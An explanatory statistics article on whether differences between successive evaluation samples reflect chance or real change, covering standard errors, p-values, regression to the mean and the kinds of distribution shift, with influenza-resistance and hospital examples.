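# Chance and systematic differences between successive evaluation samples

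## Random samples and the differences that chance produces

Successive evaluation samples are batches of cases drawn at different times and put through the same test. A public health agency uses them when it checks each winter what share of influenza viruses resist a drug, and a hospital uses them when it tries last year's diagnostic method on this year's patients. The second result almost never equals the first. Deciding whether the difference matters is harder than it looks, because such differences can have quite distinct causes.

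Suppose a test gave the right answer in 91% of cases last year and 86% this year. The difference may be due to chance, since each figure comes from a limited number of cases and this year's batch may happen to include a few more difficult ones. Or the population of cases may have changed, so that the 91% was right at the time but no longer is. This happens when the mix of cases changes or when cases that look the same as before now turn out differently, and statisticians call both distribution shift. It is also possible that somebody changed how the cases are chosen or scored. Statisticians can calculate quite precisely how large a difference chance can account for, but establishing either of the other explanations requires other evidence.

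### Populations, frames and samples

A population is all the cases that a result describes, at a stated time and place. So patients who came to a clinic in 2024 form one population and those who came in 2025 form another, even if half of them are the same people. The target population is the one in which people will use the result, and it is often later than the population that supplied the cases.

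The sampler draws from a frame, the actual list or stock of cases at hand. The textbook chapter *Sampling and Experimentation* gives an example of a misleading frame. An insurer wants to know how common malpractice suits are among doctors and plans to draw 500 names at random from the directory of a professional association. Doctors need not belong to the association, and the directory may still list some who have stopped practising. If doctors who have never faced a suit are more likely to be listed, a sample of 500 will give too low a figure, and so would a sample of 5,000. According to the chapter, statistical theory justifies conclusions only about the cases that could have entered the sample.

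In a random sample, chance determines which cases are selected from the frame, with probabilities that the sampler knows. The most basic kind is the simple random sample, in which every possible set of n cases has the same chance of selection. This is a stricter requirement than giving each case an equal chance, as an example in the course notes *Data collection and Sampling* shows. A baker's line produces loaves of twenty slices, and an inspector picks a random starting slice and then takes every twentieth one. Each slice has a one-in-twenty chance of selection, but the sample contains either only crusts or no crusts, and taking more slices does not change this.

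Sampling error is the difference between a sample's result and the population's true value that arises because the sample includes only some of the population's cases. Researchers can't observe it directly without knowing the true value, but they can calculate its typical size across all possible random samples, which is called the standard error.

The standard error covers fewer sources of error than people tend to assume. In 1936 an American magazine sent 10 million questionnaires about the coming presidential election to people on car registration lists and in telephone directories, and 2.3 million came back. For a random sample of that size, the standard error of a vote share near one half is about 0.03 of a percentage point. The magazine predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won. The lists did not represent the electorate well, and the people who replied may have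 differed from those who did not. The standard error does not measure either problem, and collecting more replies in the same way would not have fixed them.

Changes in question wording can also create a difference between samples. In another example from *Data collection and Sampling*, 51% of a Scottish sample voted for "independence for Scotland", while 34% supported "an independent Scotland separate from the United Kingdom". A pollster who switched from the first wording to the second between two years would report a fall of about 17 percentage points even if nobody had changed their mind.

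### Random selection and random assignment

Many readers know the word "random" mainly from drug trials, where it usually describes how patients are assigned to treatments rather than how they are selected for the trial. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023) explain in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* that random selection is hardly possible, because trials enrol patients who meet the entry criteria one after another as they arrive in the clinic. These patients form a convenience sample, which is unlikely to represent any definable population.

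A weather experiment shows the difference between random assignment and random sampling more clearly than medical examples do. Between 1968 and 1972, researchers in southern Florida chose 52 days on which the clouds looked suitable for seeding with silver iodide, which might increase rainfall. They divided the days at random into two groups of 26. An aeroplane flew through a cloud on each day, but its injector was loaded on only half of the days, and the crew did not know which. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because only chance could have put the rainier days into one group. The researchers did not draw the 52 days at random from a larger set, so *Sampling and Experimentation* limits the statistical conclusion to those days. An argument that similar days in the same area would behave similarly would rest on meteorology rather than on the randomisation.

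The same limit applies to nearly everything physicians learn from trials. Sherry, Passy and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment group-specific inferences in Phase III Randomized Oncology Trials*, examined 774 phase III cancer trials with 568,080 patients and found selective enrolment in all of them. Even so, 446 of the trials (58%) reported standard errors or confidence intervals for a single treatment group, as if the group were a random sample of patients with the disease. They cite a trial of the cancer drug pembrolizumab in which the 95% interval for the median survival of treated lung cancer patients began at 18.3 months. Among more representative patients in the Netherlands, the median was 15.8 months, below that interval.

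Trial statisticians have long known about the gap but disagree on how to treat it. They usually assume an infinite population of patients and reason as though the trial had sampled it without bias, an approach that *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* calls the "invoked population model". In 1988 the biostatistician John Lachin called this "a matter of faith", a passage that *Optimal Rerandomization via a Criterion that Provides Insurance Against Failed Experiments* (2019) cites with approval. The alternative is to treat the participants as the entire population and derive all the probabilities from the random assignment of treatments. *Randomization Restrictions* (2025) favours this view but acknowledges that its methods are less developed, for instance where patients' outcomes are missing. It also recommends that a trial's stated aim distinguish the target population from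 the one that the participants came from.

When someone compares a drug's success rate in a new trial with its success rate in an old one, usually neither trial has a random sample, so the printed standard error of that difference is much less justified than it appears. The difference between two drugs within one trial is better justified. Applying even that difference to other patients requires the further assumption that one treatment's advantage over the other is the same for them, which Msaouel and his co-authors call transportability.

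### How large a difference chance can make

Where both samples really are random, the arithmetic is simple. Write P₁ and P₂ for the true values in last year's and this year's populations, and e₁ and e₂ for the two sampling errors. Each result is a true value plus an error, so subtracting the first result from the second gives

observed change = (P₂ − P₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

In words, the observed change equals the change in the population's true value plus the difference of the two sampling errors. This is an identity and holds for any pair of samples whose cases somebody chose and scored in the same way. (A change of method adds a third term, which the two results alone cannot separate from the first.)

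A measured drop from 91% to 86% can therefore arise in many ways. The true value may have stayed at 90%, with errors of +1 and −4. It may have dropped from 91% to 86%, with no error in either year. It may also have dropped from 94% to 84%, with errors of −3 and +2, in which case chance hid half of a serious decline. People worry less about this last kind of case than about false alarms from chance, but it is just as possible.

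How big are the errors likely to be? Score each case 1 if the test gets it right and 0 if it does not, and let P be the true share of 1s. A case drawn at random then lies 1 − P above the average with probability P, and P below it with probability 1 − P. The mean of the squared distances is

P(1 − P)² + (1 − P)P² = P(1 − P).

This is the variance of a single case. Independent variances add, so the total over n cases has variance nP(1 − P), and the average, which is the total divided by n, has variance P(1 − P)/n. The square root of that is the standard error of a proportion:

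SE = √(P(1 − P)/n).

This is the same as the general formula that Msaouel and colleagues give for the standard error of a mean, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the cases and n is their number. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. The formula applies when the sampling frame is much larger than the sample. If the sample includes a large part of the frame, the standard error is smaller than the formula gives, and a full count has no sampling error.

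For the difference between two independent samples the variances add once more, even though one is subtracting the results, because an error in either of them can push the difference up or down:

SE of the difference = √(P₁(1 − P₁)/n₁ + P₂(1 − P₂)/n₂).

Suppose a test's true rate is 90% in both years, so any difference between the two results is due to chance. With 100 cases a year, each result has a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 4.2 points. Roughly one pair of results in five will then differ by 6 points or more. This estimate uses a normal approximation. Because results come in whole cases, "6 or more" starts at 5.5 on the normal curve, which is 1.3 standard errors from zero, and about 19% of the area under the curve lies at least that far from zero in either direction.

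| Cases in each sample | SE of one result | SE of the difference | Gap that one pair in twenty exceeds | Pairs 6 or more points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 8.3 points | about 1 in 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 1.3 points | 2.6 points | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 points | 0.42 points | 0.8 points | practically none |

We can't judge whether chance explains the difference between 91% and 86% without knowing the number of cases in each sample. If the true rate stays at 90%, a gap of 5 points or more appears in about 29% of pairs of samples with 100 cases each. With 1,000 cases each, it appears in roughly one pair in 4,500, so a gap that large is a good reason to look for what has changed.

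A common shortcut is to put a 95% confidence interval around last year's result (the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) and check whether this year's result falls inside. This suggests a change too often because this year's result also has error. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that when nothing has changed and the two standard errors are equal, the first interval contains the second result only 83% of the time. About one repeat in six therefore falls outside by chance, rather than the one in twenty that people using the shortcut expect.

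### Resistant influenza viruses in two American seasons

Influenza surveillance provides a real pair of samples. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects specimens from state laboratories to see how many influenza viruses resist the antiviral drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). A new strain of H1N1 influenza caused a pandemic in 2009. *Characteristics of Patients with Oseltamivir-Resistant Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States* (Graitcer, Gubareva and colleagues, 2011) reported 37 resistant viruses among 6,740, or 0.5%, from April 2009 to June 2010. *Oseltamivir-Resistant Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Virus Infections, United States, 2010–11* (Storms, Gubareva and colleagues, 2012) reported 35 among 3,652, or 1.0%, in the following season.

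To test whether chance could have done this, assume that it did. Both seasons then share one true rate, and the best estimate of it comes from pooling them: 72 resistant viruses among 10,392, or 0.69%. At that rate one would expect about 47 resistant viruses in the first season and 25 in the second, so the first season had ten too few and the second ten too many. The standard error of the difference is

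√(0.00693 × 0.99307 × (1/6,740 + 1/3,652)) = 0.0017,

or 0.17 of a percentage point. The observed difference, before rounding, is 0.41 of a point. Dividing the second number by the first gives z, the difference counted in standard errors, and here z is about 2.4. On the normal curve 1.6% of pairs lie that far apart or farther, in either direction. Storms and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which for two proportions is the same calculation with z squared, and reported p = 0.02.

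This p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if chance were operating alone and every other assumption behind the calculation held. It is not a 2% probability that chance produced the rise. Greenland and colleagues call that reading completely backwards, since a number calculated by assuming chance alone cannot also be the probability of that assumption. Nor does the p-value give the chance that a third season would again show more resistance than the first. Such mistakes are common, even among professionals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret such results. In one of them, 80% of the people who taught research methods gave a wrong answer to at least one of six true-or-false questions about a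 significant result.

A p-value is a little easier to interpret as a number of coin flips, which Msaouel and colleagues recommend calculating by taking the logarithm of p to base 2 and dropping the minus sign. For the influenza comparison this gives about six, so if chance alone were at work, the result would be about as surprising as six tails in a row from a fair coin. That is some evidence against chance alone, though fair coins do sometimes land tails six times in a row. The result is also fragile, because p would have been 0.07 if the second season had had 31 resistant viruses instead of 35.

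The two seasons also show why Greenland and colleagues warn against comparing intervals by eye. The 95% interval runs from 0.37% to 0.73% for the first season and from 0.64% to 1.27% for the second. The direct test gives p = 0.02, even though the intervals overlap, which many readers would take to mean that the seasons do not differ. The interval for the difference is more useful than either, running from about 0.05 to 0.77 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a rise too small to matter to one that more than doubled the rate.

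All of this assumes random sampling, but the CDC did not sample at random. It asked each laboratory for the first five influenza specimens of every two-week period, along with a further batch for genetic screening. A laboratory with few specimens may therefore send all of them while a busy one sends a small fraction, and nobody knows the probability that a given patient's virus was included. Storms and colleagues warned that differences between states in surveillance and in numbers of specimens may have made their data less representative. Among the 44 states that sent more than 20 specimens, resistance ranged from 0% to 5.6%, but in a state with 36 specimens, two resistant viruses are enough to produce a rate of 5.6%.

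The method also changed between the seasons. Laboratories had to supply the extra batch every week in 2009–10 and every two weeks in 2010–11, and Storms and colleagues added results from seven states' own surveillance for the later season. The end date of the earlier count of 6,740 is also uncertain, because Storms and colleagues describe it as running to September 2010, three months longer than the original report does. Graitcer and colleagues suspected that doctors had sent in some specimens because they already thought the drug was failing, since half of the patients with resistant viruses had been taking it for 11 days or more when the specimen was taken. Such selection inflates the rate, so if there was less of it in the second season, the real rise was larger than the published one.

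A second difference between the seasons is much harder to attribute to chance. In 2009–10, only 4 of the 35 patients with resistant viruses had not taken oseltamivir beforehand, compared with 25 of 34 in 2010–11 (z above 5). A patient who never took the drug probably caught the resistant virus from another person, so Storms and colleagues inferred a low level of spread in the community. They found this worrying because resistance in an older, seasonal H1N1 virus had risen from under 1% to over 99% within two seasons. A change in which patients doctors tested might partly explain the shift, given the suspicion about the first season's specimens. But surveillance in the United Kingdom showed the same change in the same winter, which a quirk of American specimen collection would not produce. The rise in the overall rate remains the weaker of the two findings.

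### False alarms and flattering first results

A person who tests repeatedly runs into two further effects of chance. One comes from sheer repetition. At the usual threshold of p below 0.05, a comparison in which nothing has changed still gives a false alarm 5% of the time and stays quiet the other 95%. If someone makes n independent comparisons, all of them stay quiet with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

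1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With ten comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%, the example given in *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for 'omics data*. With twelve, it is 46%, so a team that checks a stable test every month should expect to find a false change in nearly half of all years. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.004. This reduces sensitivity, because a real change must then be larger to be detected. Control charts, which are used to monitor long series of measurements, also set wider limits than a single test would.

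The 46% figure assumes that the comparisons are independent. If the team compares all twelve months with the same first sample, every comparison contains that sample's error. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is then below 46%, but false alarms tend to occur together. A first sample that is high by chance makes month after month look like a decline, and the repetition looks like confirmation.

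The same problem arises on a small scale in the influenza study. Storms and colleagues report four p-values: 0.02 for the rate, under 0.0001 for prior use of the drug, and 0.18 and 0.48 for two trends over the months of the season. If the four tests were independent and there were no real differences or trends, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time. Dividing the threshold by four gives 0.0125. The p-value for prior drug use is well below this, but the one for the rate is slightly above it. Whether the four tests belong to one family is a matter of judgement.

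The other effect is regression to the mean. Francis Galton described it more than a century ago, when he noticed that tall parents have children who are on average shorter than themselves, and short parents have taller ones. *Implementation Science Workshop* treats every measured value as a true value plus or minus an element of chance. An unusually high first reading was probably raised by chance. The second reading has a new element of chance, which is unlikely to raise it as much, so it tends to be lower. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of an exceptional midterm mark, which tends to be followed by a less exceptional final mark even though the student has become no less able.

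In the identity for observed change, e₁ averages zero for a sample that nobody singled out, but more than zero for one that attracted attention because its result was good. In the second case, the expected change is negative even when P₁ and P₂ are equal. If twenty laboratories each try the same test on 100 random cases, and the true rate is 90% everywhere, the best of the twenty results will be about 95% on average. When that laboratory repeats the test, its expected result is 90%. This drop of about five points is as large as that of the test that went from 91% to 86%, even though the true rate has not changed.

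Laboratories do differ in reality, and then the fall is only partial. If the true rates spread around an average M with variance V, and each result has a standard error SE, the expected second result (with roughly normal distributions) is

M + (first result − M) × V/(V + SE²).

Suppose laboratories' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around an average of 90%, and each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. Half of a laboratory's measured difference from the average can then be expected to persist, so a laboratory that scored 96% should expect about 93% next time. With larger samples, this fraction approaches one and the expected shift towards the average shrinks.

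Medical journals select in this way on a large scale, because they are less likely to publish trials with negative results. Msaouel and colleagues show how much this may exaggerate a drug's benefit, using a trial of pembrolizumab after kidney cancer. The published hazard ratio was 0.68, meaning that at any given time the treated patients relapsed or died at 68% of the rate in the placebo group. Msaouel and colleagues adjusted for the exaggeration typical of published trials, based on a pattern from 23,551 earlier ones, and this raised the estimate to 0.76. The drug still looks useful, but the adjustment alone, without a repeat of the trial, removes about a quarter of its apparent benefit.

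The mistake can also happen in the other direction. Health programmes often enrol the patients with the highest costs in one year, and those patients will on average cost less the next year with or without the programme. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, this drop is easily mistaken for a success. When a test's first result looks too good, one can take the same precaution by drawing a second random sample from the first year's frame, if the frame still exists, and using it as the baseline for next year's result. Nobody chose the second sample for its result, so its error is zero on average.

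## The ways a population can change between two samples

A difference between two results is systematic if it would remain with infinitely large samples. The idea comes from the science of measurement, where IUPAC, the international union of chemists, defines systematic error as the mean of an infinite number of measurements of the same quantity minus its true value. San José State University's *Review Questions for Chapter 12*, written for epidemiology students, include one about which type of error would disappear in an infinitely large study and which would not.

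Both sources compare a measurement with the truth, but two evaluation samples are compared with each other. A systematic difference between them therefore need not be a mistake, since each result may be right for its own year. The observed change is (P₂ − P₁) + (e₂ − e₁), where P is the population value and e is the sampling error. Larger samples shrink both sampling errors towards zero, leaving the population change, P₂ − P₁.

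One can often work out what an infinite sample would show, even though nobody can draw one. The lucky laboratory that scored 95% and then 90% would have scored 90% both times, so its decline was due to chance. The 17-point gap between the two Scottish questions about independence would remain, because the effect of the wording doesn't depend on how many people answer.

### Changes in features and outcomes

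Statisticians describe a population by P(X, Y), the share of its cases that have each combination of X and Y. X stands for the recorded features of a case and Y for its outcome. One can split this in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

P(Y | X) is the share of each outcome among cases with given features, and P(X | Y) is the share of each set of features among cases with a given outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines the main types of distribution shift by which of P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) change and which stay the same.

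Suppose an emergency department uses a crude rule that predicts patients who arrive by ambulance will need a hospital bed and patients who walk in won't. X is the way a patient arrives and Y is whether the hospital admits them. Last year 80% of patients walked in, and the hospital admitted 5% of them. It admitted 75% of the 20% who came by ambulance. The rule was therefore right for 95% of walk-in patients and 75% of ambulance patients, or 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 91% overall. This year it is right for 86% of patients, and the samples are too large for chance to explain the drop.

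One possibility is that ambulances now bring 45% of the patients, while the hospital admits the same share of each group as before. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The rule makes more mistakes because more patients belong to the group it misclassifies more often.

Alternatively, the mix of patients may be the same as last year, but the hospital has opened a day clinic and now admits only half of the ambulance patients. This is concept shift, because patients with the same recorded features now have different outcomes than they did last year.

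Serious illness may instead have become more common, while seriously ill people are as likely to call an ambulance as before. This is label shift, in which P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Last year, 79% of the patients the hospital admitted had come by ambulance, compared with 6% of those it sent home. If these shares hold and the hospital now admits 53% of all patients, the rule is right for 86% of them.

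| | Arrive by ambulance | Walk-ins admitted | Ambulance patients admitted | All patients admitted | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20% | 5% | 75% | 19% | 91% |
| Covariate shift | 45% | 5% | 75% | 36.5% | 86% |
| Concept shift | 20% | 5% | 50% | 14% | 86% |
| Label shift | 45% | 20% | 94% | 53% | 86% |

The share of patients admitted changes in every row, so a change in P(Y) does not by itself indicate label shift. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), as González and colleagues point out. In this example, a patient who walks in is now four times as likely to need a bed. Researchers usually use the term concept shift only when the features within each outcome class have changed too.

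The classification also depends on which variables the analyst recorded. Suppose the hospital admits 90% of severe ambulance cases and 40% of mild ones. If severe cases drop from 70% to 20% of ambulance patients, the share admitted falls from 75% to 50%, as in the concept shift row. An analyst who recorded severity would call this covariate shift, since only the mix of severe and mild cases changed, but one who recorded only the mode of arrival would call it concept shift.

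*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) gives a clear example of concept shift. The study used American insurance records to try to predict which patients would have an inpatient consultation within three months. Between 2018 and 2019, the share who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure, but only from 0.52% to 0.35% among all patients. Medicare, the public insurance that covers mainly older Americans, had stopped paying for these consultations, and heart failure is more common among its members. Heart failure had been a good predictor of a consultation, but it became a much poorer one.

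### Label shift and the meaning of a positive result

Label shift can mislead people interpreting a medical test, even when the test itself has not changed. The sensitivity of a test is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose both are 90% and half of the people tested have the condition. Among 1,000 people, 450 of the 500 with the condition test positive, and so do 50 of the 500 without it, so 450 of the 500 positive results, or 90%, are correct.

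Now let the condition become rarer, so that only 5% have it. Of 1,000 people, 50 have the condition and 45 of them test positive. The other 950 people produce 95 false positives. Only 45 of the 140 positive results are correct, or about 32%. With prevalence π, the general formula is

share of positives that are correct = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

A doctor who learned to trust the test when the condition was common will now be wrong about two in three patients who test positive. The doctor would not discover this by rechecking the test's sensitivity, specificity or overall accuracy, because all three are 90% at either prevalence.

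Label shift is easy to correct when its assumption holds. As *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, Bayes' theorem turns the old probabilities into new ones once the new class shares are known. Here, a positive result used to mean odds of 9 to 1 that the person had the condition. The odds of having it before any test have since dropped from 1:1 to 1:19, so the odds after a positive result are also divided by 19. They are now 9 to 19, a probability of 32%.

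The new prevalence can be estimated without finding out who has the condition. In the second group 14% of people test positive, but 10% would do so even if everyone were healthy. González and colleagues describe a standard method that subtracts this false-positive rate and divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates: (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%. The method assumes that P(X | Y) stays constant. If the condition becomes rarer because the severe cases disappear, and the test is worse at finding mild ones, the test's sensitivity falls along with the prevalence and the correction gives a wrong answer. González and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to verify in practice.

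Choosing the wrong assumption can lead to large planning errors. Suppose the emergency department knows that ambulances now bring 45% of its patients but has no admission figures yet. It will plan beds for 36.5% of patients if it assumes covariate shift and for 53% if it assumes label shift. The arrivals fit both assumptions equally well. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under the paper's assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish the two, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that the resulting estimates tend to differ conspicuously. The department therefore has to choose based on what it knows about the causes of the change. If illness makes people call ambulances and has become more common, label shift is the natural assumption. If a nearby walk-in clinic has opened and taken away patients with minor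 complaints, covariate shift may be closer.

Real populations can change in more than one of these ways at once. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), critics have found the assumption of pure covariate or pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and statisticians have proposed models that combine the two. But a model that allows more kinds of change needs more information to determine which one happened.

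### Changes in measurement

So far this section has assumed accurate records, but the way features are recorded can also change while the population stays the same. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write the true features as X and the features in the database, which are all an analyst sees, as X*. A change in recording is then a change in P(X* | X).

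One example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. Alternatively, a database join may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and entered zero for them. These subscribers listen as much as ever and are no more likely to leave.

Suppose 10% of a service's subscribers are inactive, and that 60% of inactive subscribers and 5% of active subscribers cancel. The service loses 10.5% of its subscribers. Next month the database lists 55% as inactive. If they really are inactive, the service will lose about 35%. If a failed join has made half of the active subscribers look inactive, it will still lose 10.5%. The recorded activity is identical in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which has happened.

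The failed join also produces something that looks like concept shift. Once the cancellations are recorded, only 15% of the subscribers marked inactive have left, instead of 60%. Most of these subscribers were never inactive, but an analyst might conclude that inactive subscribers have become more loyal. Repairing the join would solve the problem, whereas retraining the prediction model on these records would build the fault into it. The same ambiguity can make estimates of a model's current performance wrong when they are based on new features alone.

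Changes in measurement can affect outcomes too. Ji and colleagues found that models trained in 2017 to predict low kidney function did poorly in 2018. Laboratories had switched to another formula for calculating kidney function from a blood test and filed the results under another code. A model that correctly predicted a low reading could be marked wrong because the reading was filed under the new code. When the researchers merged the six kidney function codes into one outcome, its frequency stayed between 2.5% and 3.1% over the years, and the 2017 model did as well on 2018 patients as a model trained in 2018. Ji and colleagues classify this as label shift, which is correct for the outcome as recorded. But measurement change describes it better, because the patients' kidneys had not changed.

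Some changes fall between a measurement problem and a real change in the population. A damaged sensor is a measurement problem, although González and colleagues treat it as a form of covariate shift. When doctors start to order a blood test less often, the patients are the same but the records reflect different care. The interpretation depends on whether someone could restore the old result by fixing the records.

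### The pace of change and its causes

A population can change suddenly, and then a result's exact age matters less than whether it predates the change. Ji and colleagues examined 1,010 prediction tasks, each covering one medical outcome in one year from 2015 to 2020. They counted a shift when a model trained on that year's data clearly outperformed the previous year's model on that year's patients. This happened in 98 tasks, 62 of them in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

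Gradual change is harder to notice. If a test loses one percentage point of accuracy a year and its users draw 1,000 cases each year, the yearly loss is well within the range of chance. Comparing each year with the one before will usually miss the loss, yet after five years the test is five points less accurate. Comparing the latest year with the first is more likely to show the decline.

Some changes are seasonal. A model that forecasts toy sales may do worse every December and recover every January, so the fair comparison for this December is last December. Other changes reverse without following a calendar. In 2020 the share of patients in the insurance records who had a colonoscopy within three months dropped from 1.2% to 0.8%, as American guidelines advised postponing non-urgent care. If such care resumes in its old form, a model from 2019 may become useful again, so discarding it would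 be premature.

People can also cause a change by acting on the result. If the streaming service offers a discount to every subscriber whom its model predicts will leave, some of them will stay, and the model will look less accurate because the company acted successfully on its predictions. Similarly, prescribing a drug widely can favour resistant microbes. The speed of such changes depends partly on how heavily people rely on the result, so relying on it less may slow them. Medicare's payment rule, by contrast, would have altered the number of consultations whether or not anyone was predicting them.

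### Biased sampling and later change

A result can also disagree with today's population because the original sample never represented a population of interest. For example, the makers of the earlier test, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity, might try it on 500 people with the condition and 500 without, and report that 90% of positive results are correct. A clinic where 5% of patients have always had the condition then adopts the test and finds that only 32% of positive results are correct. These figures are the same as in the example of falling prevalence, but here prevalence stayed constant. They differ because the makers chose a sample in which the condition was ten times as common as among the clinic's patients.

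The two situations differ in what a random sample from the target population would have shown on the day of the first test. A result of 32% would mean that the original sampling was biased and the published figure was wrong at the time, while a result of 90% would mean that the figure was right then and later change has made it wrong. The infinite-sample test can't distinguish the two situations, because the gap between 90% and 32% would remain in both.

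Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an example in which no time passed between the samples. A program labelled language models' answers by whether they contained an unsupported claim, and another language model provided the reference labels. For answers that followed a neutral prompt, 67% of the program's positive labels agreed with the reference in a sample that deliberately included many difficult answers. In a balanced sample, 23 out of 24 (96%) agreed, though this figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. A reader who saw 96% in one report and 67% in a later one could easily conclude that the program had deteriorated, although both samples came from the same study.

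Bias and later change can occur together. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies cases where the mix of features has shifted and some outcomes are never observed. For instance, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records would misrepresent applicants as a whole even if the applicants never changed. If a recession then brings in different applicants, the records are also out of date. Collecting newer records in the same way accounts for the change in applicants but doesn't remove the bias.

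### Why the size of a shift does not determine its effect

It seems natural to expect a large shift to do more harm than a small one. Under covariate shift there is a simple reason why this can fail. Let a(x) be the share of cases with features x that a system gets right. Its accuracy is then

A = Σ P(x) × a(x),

a weighted average over all kinds of cases. Covariate shift changes the weights P(x) and leaves each a(x) alone. If a test is right for 90% of men and 90% of women, a clinic can go from half women to nine-tenths women without any effect on accuracy. In the emergency department the mix matters because the rule gets 95% of one group right and 75% of the other.

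A shift of any kind that changes the make-up of only 4% of the population can move overall accuracy by at most 4 points. Other scores have no such limit. When the condition in the testing example drops from 5% of people to 1%, only 4 people in 100 have changed class, but the share of positive results that are correct falls from 32% to 8%. The much larger drop in prevalence from 50% to 5% did not change overall accuracy.

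Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found a similar disparity in supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms, on data from before February 2020. Each model gave a set of possible answers, which Lee calibrated on data from February to July 2020 to contain the right answer about 90% of the time. On later orders, the share of sets containing the right answer stayed at 99.9% for one task but fell from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms.

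Three standard shift-detection methods flagged all eight tasks, and the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the damage (the rank correlations were 0.19 or less, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Eight tasks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but Lee's explanation fits the formula well. Two of the three models that failed badly depended mainly on the sales document number, and only 2% of all document numbers in the old and new data appeared in both. The model that held up could also use the sales organisation, for which the overlap was 61%. The pandemic was the same for all the models, but the features they relied on changed by different amounts.

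Statistical significance is an even worse guide to the harm a shift does, because the same shift becomes more significant as the number of records grows. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, followed three sales forecasting models in March 2022. In one data set, the distribution of forecasts had shifted since training with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. But with 332,000 records in each sample, a gap of a third of a percentage point between the two cumulative distributions is significant at the usual 5% level. The forecast errors were stable for all three models. The study had at most a few weeks of data, so it can't show that the shifts would have stayed harmless.

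A stable score can also hide a shift that matters. The 2019 model for colonoscopies scored higher on 2020 patients than on 2019 patients, but a model trained on 2020 data did better still. In the insurance study, 9.7% of the tasks showed a shift among all patients, but 93.0% showed one in at least some subgroup. The second number is high partly because the researchers used an algorithm to find the patients whom the old model served worst. They confirmed each finding on patients not used in the search, so it is unlikely that most of these subgroups arose by chance.

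Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, use a search of this kind to prepare for shifts that have not happened yet. Their method finds the subgroup of a chosen size in which a model performs worst. In last year's emergency department, the worst 40% of patients would be all those who came by ambulance and an equal number who walked in, and the rule is right for 85% of them. So if neither ambulance patients nor walk-ins become more than two and a half times as common, covariate shift can't reduce accuracy below 85%.

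The method can also vary one part of the population and hold another fixed, for instance by changing how often doctors order a test while keeping the patients' ages the same. But it can only reweight cases already observed. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that data from an emergency department do not reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, where things happen that never happen in an emergency department. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the existing definition of concept shift fails when two populations do not cover the same kinds of cases, because a new kind of case has no earlier outcome to compare with.

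## How drug resistance can overturn an earlier result

Consider an invented drug A. It cures 95% of infections with susceptible microbes but only 20% of infections with resistant ones, where patients recover mostly through their own immunity. If r is the resistant share of infections, then

cure rate = 0.95 × (1 − r) + 0.20 × r = 0.95 − 0.75r.

Drug A cures 91% of patients in a year when 5% of infections are resistant, but only 50% in a year when 60% are resistant. The drug still acts on resistant and susceptible microbes as it did before, and the 91% was correct for the patients in whom it was measured.

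Rising resistance can also make the better of two drugs the worse one. Suppose drug B works by another mechanism and cures 80% of infections, whether or not they resist drug A. Drug A's cure rate, 0.95 − 0.75r, equals 0.80 when r, the resistant share of infections, is 20%, so A is better below that level and B is better above it. A hospital that compared the drugs at 5% resistance would rightly choose A. If it still used A at 60% resistance, it would cure 30 fewer patients in every hundred than with B.

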